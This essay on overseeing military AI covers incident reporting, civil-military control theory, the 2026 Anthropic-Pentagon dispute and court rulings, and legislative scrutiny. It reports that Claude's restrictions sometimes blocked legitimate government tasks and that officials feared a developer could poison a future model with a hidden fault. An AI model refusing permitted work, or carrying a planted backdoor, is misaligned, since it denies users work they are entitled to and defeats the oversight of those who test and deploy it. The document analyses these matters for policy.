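The definition of an incident should include near misses and cases where people rejected correct advice. If a scheme recorded only the machine's errors, commanders would learn to distrust the machine in general, and the scheme would have missed the Vincennes crew's misreading of correct data. Near misses are far more common than disasters, and the people involved survive and can explain what happened. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) relays a report that a person's analysis relied on false claims from an AI model. The account is second-hand, but if it is correct, other analysts who use the same model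 need to know what the model got wrong.

People will report their own mistakes only if doing so is reasonably safe. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake if they report it promptly. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so pilots aren't reporting to the agency that could punish them. A military scheme could offer similar protection to an analyst who nearly approved a school as a target, while leaving possible crimes to prosecutors.

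Investigators need access to the logs and the companies' engineers, and they should not work for the office that bought the system. In Britain, the Defence Accident Investigation Branch could carry out such investigations, since it is part of a safety authority that is independent of the individual armed services. The branch does not appear to have published an investigation of AI decision support. The scheme also needs to record how often people use each system, because five failures in 100 uses are far more worrying than five in 100,000.

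A full investigation is usually too slow to protect anyone in the current campaign. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the American military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the school site. The preliminary assessment took about 12 days. At their average pace, American forces would have struck roughly 4,000 targets in that time. The formal investigation was expected to take months, while the main campaign lasted 38 days. On the first evening, Central Command could have ordered staff to check new photographs before striking any site with an old file, even without knowing whether Maven was at fault. It may have done so without announcing it. Such a warning should also go to other users, including NATO allies, whose files may be just as old.

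Restricting one function is often better than withdrawing a whole system. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, and another leaked fuel during air-to-air refuelling in 2007. The RAF then stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air but kept flying them. A force could similarly stop Maven from recommending buildings as targets and keep using it to track missile launchers. Complete withdrawal makes sense when nobody can tell which function failed, or when the fault affects all of them. Regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, grounded it after the second, and did not let it carry passengers in the United States again for about 20 months.

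Before restoring a function, testers should try the corrected version on the case that caused the accident and on others like it. For Minab, they could compile a list of 300 former military buildings, some of which have become schools, clinics or shops, and count how many the software still recommends as targets. If they tested only the school, developers could pass by correcting a single record. The person who decides whether to restore the function should not be the one who promised to field it quickly, and should be able to keep it switched off if the results are poor.

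The Pentagon's 2026 order to remove Claude does not appear to have been a withdrawal of this kind. Kane and Chaudhry describe a dispute over Anthropic's attempts to enforce limits on how the military used Claude, not over the model's performance in Iran.

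## Political leaders, the military and the companies

Elected leaders decide when and how a democracy uses force, but they depend on officers who know far more about it. A minister who wants to know whether a plan will work usually has to ask the people who wrote it. This is a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of controlling someone who acts on your behalf and knows more than you do. AI adds a second one, because officers in turn depend on companies that know more about the software than they do.

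The right to give orders doesn't solve this problem. In *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, an article for the Australian Army's research centre, Brooks argues that civilian control is a continuous process of oversight that very few democracies have fully developed. According to research by Anit Mukherjee that Brooks cites, Indian civil servants firmly control the armed forces but often discount officers' expertise, which has harmed procurement and planning. A minister could similarly have full authority to switch off an AI system without knowing when to do it.

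### Three theories of civilian control

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a bargain in which politicians set the aims and leave officers to run military matters, and officers stay out of politics. He thought officers would keep their side because they belong to a profession, with special expertise, a duty to society and standards that members enforce on each other.

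The bargain depends on separating political questions from military ones, but AI software often mixes them. Suppose the launcher detector raises an alert whenever its score passes a threshold. A lower threshold finds more launchers but also flags more tractors by mistake. An engineer might quickly pick the default threshold without realising that it affects how many farmers the government puts at risk for each launcher found.

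Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) relies less on professional ethics. Civilians choose how closely to monitor officers. Officers then choose whether to do what civilians want or what they themselves prefer, depending on how much the two differ and how likely civilians are to catch and punish them. Open disobedience is rare, but an officer might exaggerate the cost of an option the minister favours. Feaver also holds that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers may warn against a bad policy but not block it.

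Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) describes how Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion kept questioning their generals, sometimes about small details. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue" because both sides speak bluntly but the politician has the final say. He thinks President Johnson's main failure in Vietnam was that he did not press his generals on whether their strategy could work, though critics of such questioning often point to Johnson because he helped to choose bombing targets. A minister would likewise do better to ask to see ten of an AI system's recommendations that turned out to be wrong than to approve targets personally.

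### The chain from leaders to companies

None of these books is about AI suppliers, so applying them to companies is an inference. The closest established research is on private security companies. Deborah Avant argued in *The Market for Force* (2005) that hiring them tends to strengthen presidents and ministers and weaken legislators, who find it harder to see what contractors are doing. Buying software may well have the same effect. The table below is also an inference and describes a typical Western democracy.

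| Who relies on whom | Who can check | Who can refuse | Who bears the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators on ministers | Committees and auditors, mostly using the ministry's own information | Legislators, by withholding money or changing the law | Ministers |
| Ministers on officers | Ministers' staff and independent testers | Ministers can reject a plan; officers must refuse clearly unlawful orders | Ministers politically, commanders legally |
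| Officers on the company that supplies the whole system | Military testers and users | Officers can reject the product; the company can decline the contract | Usually the commander or operator |
| That company on the developer of the AI model | The company's engineers, and outside evaluators if the developer lets them in | Either company can walk away | Unclear |

Huntington's bargain doesn't fit the companies well. A software company might offer to handle the technology and leave the war to the generals, but its work isn't a profession in Huntington's sense. No professional body can strike off a programmer for a misleading accuracy figure, and the company also has to satisfy shareholders and other customers.

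Feaver's approach fits better. If hiding a fault is worth $50 million to a company and the military has a 10% chance of discovering it, only a penalty above $500 million makes hiding it unprofitable on average. If the chance is 50%, a penalty above $100 million is enough. A ministry that hires good testers can therefore rely on smaller penalties, which is useful because it can't easily impose a huge penalty on a company it can't replace.

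Anthropic also cannot see what military users ask Claude. It knows how the model tends to fail, and the officers know what they are using it for, but someone has to combine that knowledge, which is much of an integrator's job. Warnings can also get lost on the way up. If the developer, the supplier and the general each pass on 80% of serious warnings, the minister hears only about half of them.

Cohen's persistent questioner would sometimes bypass intermediaries and talk directly to the engineer, or to the analyst who uses the system every day. This works only if they can answer freely. If a general has rehearsed the answers with the analyst, the questioner will hear only what the general has already said.

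### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Despite the limits, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

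In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for AI. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

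Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The California court pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

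Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The war with Iran began the following day, and Central Command used Claude in the opening strikes, an unusually clear case of reliance without trust.

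Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. On 5 March the department ordered its components to remove Claude within 180 days.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's ban in late March, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other law. MeriTalk reported that this left Anthropic barred from defence contracts but free to work with other agencies.

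On 1 May the department went from one AI company on its most secret networks to eight. This made it easier to do without any one supplier, which is the simplest protection against a company's veto. But the number of evaluators did not increase to match, as Kane and Chaudhry complain, so the department's ability to choose well among suppliers improved little.

The courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found no reason to expect sabotage. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

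On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that Anthropic's restrictions could count as such a risk whatever the company's motives, and that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

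On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case against the Department of War (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

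The exclusion is still in force. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete. The 180-day period had ended about ten days earlier, so the department seems to have needed longer than it planned, even though it was determined to drop the model.

### What the department did not trust

Both courts discussed trust. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the judge concluded that "trust" was the only remaining factor unique to Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department was uncertain whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended", which is nearly what distrust means.

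Some of that uncertainty was about the model, and testing could reduce it. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The California court describes one incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A commander needs to know how often a model will refuse a legitimate task. By the rule of three, a new version that refused none of 3,000 realistic military tasks would probably refuse fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks of that kind.

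The other concerns were about Anthropic itself. Michael wrote in March that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The California court found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government later argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Ordinary tests could miss a deliberately hidden fault, so the worry has some basis. But it applies to every developer, and nothing in the record suggested that Anthropic was more likely than its rivals to sabotage a model.

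The government's own position also makes the worry look less serious. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the California court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a military national security system. If officials really feared sabotage, they would presumably want to keep Claude's code out too.

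One incident did involve a real operation. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude, which made Michael doubt whether the company would let the software keep working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record link the incident to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A general might still reasonably dislike a supplier that asks questions about a secret raid, but suppliers need to ask how the military uses their products so they can warn it when a product is unsuitable.

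### Who should decide how the military uses a model

Voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not a company's chief executive. If companies decided which lawful operations their products may support, a few unelected people would gain influence over national defence. In Feaver's terms, the government has a right to be wrong, and a supplier that blocks a lawful policy takes that right away. If eight suppliers each have their own list of prohibited uses, an officer also has to remember what each model may be used for, possibly in the middle of a battle.

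The government's argument is strongest against vetoes during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. The company may have meant this as a concession, but no commander facing incoming missiles should have to phone a supplier. A commander can plan around a fixed limit in the contract, even though it is less flexible.

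However, a civilian firm can normally decline a sale, whereas officers must carry out lawful orders or resign. The California court stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. Feaver worries about agents who agree to do something and then quietly do something else, and a company that refuses openly before signing is doing the opposite.

"Lawful" is also a low standard for a machine. A detector that is wrong 40% of the time may be lawful for some uses and still be a bad idea. By refusing a use, a developer can pass on what it knows about the model's failures. If the government punishes the refusal, other developers will learn to keep their doubts to themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In an October article for DefenseScoop,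 Vincent (2026) describes a brief in which 17 former officials from both parties argue that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors".

When a supplier says its model can't do a task reliably, testers can check the claim. Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was mainly of this kind. The department could have responded by testing Claude in the proposed use, which Directive 3000.09 would require anyway before it fielded such a weapon. Bad results would have made the contract term almost irrelevant, while good results would have left Anthropic with a much weaker argument.

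A company that says its model shouldn't do something is making a claim about values, which no test can settle. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was partly a claim about values. A supplier may still refuse, but its refusal protects the public only until a rival accepts. Maven continued after Google left in 2018, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If Americans want a reliable limit on surveillance, Congress has to write it into law.

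The most defensible arrangement is probably for governments to decide on lawful uses and for suppliers to state their limits before they sign a contract. A government that dislikes the limits can buy elsewhere. It goes too far if it also tries to stop the supplier from doing business with anyone else, because a supplier that risks losing all its customers is no longer free to be honest about its limits.

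### Advice on going to war

A government could also use AI to advise it on whether to start a war. Such advice is harder to check than targeting, where a force can at least go back and see what it hit. As Müller and colleagues point out, nobody can know what would have happened without the war, so nobody can show that the advice was wrong. A country also makes very few such decisions, and each typically involves a new enemy.

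Suppose that an AI system warns a president that a neighbour is about to attack.

| | The president strikes first | The president waits |
|---|---|---|
| **The neighbour was going to attack** | War, and nobody can confirm the warning | The attack confirms the warning |
| **The neighbour was not going to attack** | War, and nobody can refute the warning | Nothing happens, so the warning was wrong, unless the president's preparations deterred an attack |

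When leaders act on a warning, a correct warning and a false one look the same from outside, so the system's record can come only from warnings that leaders did not act on. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and he was proved right when no missiles arrived.

The KGB also used a computer model to estimate how vulnerable the Soviet Union was, according to a 1990 review for the American president's intelligence advisory board. The model compared Soviet strength with American strength, which it fixed at 100. Soviet officials thought a score of about 60 was fairly safe, but by 1984 it had fallen to around 45. No attack came, but this didn't refute the model, because a country can be weak without anyone wanting to attack it. Some of the intelligence behind the Soviet fears was poor.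 Moscow had asked for alarming signs, so KGB officers abroad reported ones they didn't believe themselves.

Leaders can still get some useful evidence by having the advice split into claims that someone can check and judgements that nobody can. Müller and colleagues distinguish between AI that detects vehicles in an image, AI that finds patterns in an enemy's movements and AI that proposes courses of action. Testers can measure vehicle detection quite well but can hardly measure the quality of proposed courses of action. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American and British leaders said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors could check that claim and later found no stockpiles, but nobody can check whether the region would have been more peaceful without the war.

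A leader can also ask for the system's record on smaller forecasts, such as whether a brigade will leave its barracks by Friday. If the system gave 200 events a 70% chance, about 140 of them should have happened. If only 100 did, it is overconfident. A good record would be only weak evidence that the system can forecast wars, which are rarer and stranger. Even a source that correctly predicts the start of a war may still misjudge how it will go. In early 2022 American intelligence correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, but officials also feared that Kyiv might fall within days.

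The leader's staff could run the system again without its most important source, or with the enemy's movements described in different words. If the advice changes from "wait" to "strike", the leader learns that it has a weak basis. The staff could also ask people who haven't seen the system's answer to argue the case independently. These checks can expose bad advice while there is still time to reject it, but they don't validate the advice.

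Fear of blame may push leaders towards following an AI system's warning. A president who ignores a warning and then suffers an attack has an obvious failure to explain, while one who follows a false warning can always say that the enemy was about to strike. Lushenko expects that leaders who adopt a machine's recommendations and then lose a war could face anything from censure to removal from office or command. But a leader who starts an unnecessary war and wins it may never have to answer for acting on the warning.

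### What legislatures can see and require

Legislators can hold hearings, demand secret briefings, withhold money and change the law. In the United States, both houses of Congress have armed services committees that regularly question Pentagon leaders, often in private. But Brooks notes concerns that their staffs are sometimes overburdened or lack the expertise they need. A committee with such a staff might obtain a test report and not notice that it contains no results for bad weather.

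The Anthropic dispute shows how a right to information can fail. Under the older supply-chain law, the defense secretary must tell the relevant committees which less drastic measures he considered and why they would not work. The California court found that Hegseth sent six identical notices without any such discussion, and the designation took effect anyway. The court also refers to Congress's "failure to request further information", although the committees could have requested it by letter.

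Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has stronger powers in some respects. Its budget committee has long had to approve defence contracts worth more than €25 million, and the Bundestag has to approve armed missions abroad. German legislators can therefore ask for test results while they can still stop a purchase. But the threshold is based on price, and a cheap software licence can be more dangerous than an expensive lorry. Approving a contract also doesn't give legislators a say over each later version of the software. In an emergency, such as a crisis in which AI warns of an imminent attack, the government can send troops first and seek approval afterwards.

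Any legislature that funds military AI could make the money conditional on receiving, in secret if necessary, the system's error rate in each main condition of use, the limits the supplier places on its use, the name of whoever can approve a new version, and a list of serious warnings from testers or developers. It would also need a few technical staff with security clearances to read the answers.

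Legislators don't always want to know about a system's failures, because a committee that receives a warning and approves the money anyway shares the blame. Brooks thinks public pressure makes politicians take on oversight they would otherwise neglect. The public can't press for answers about a system whose failures are secret, but it can ask whether the committee has seen those failures.
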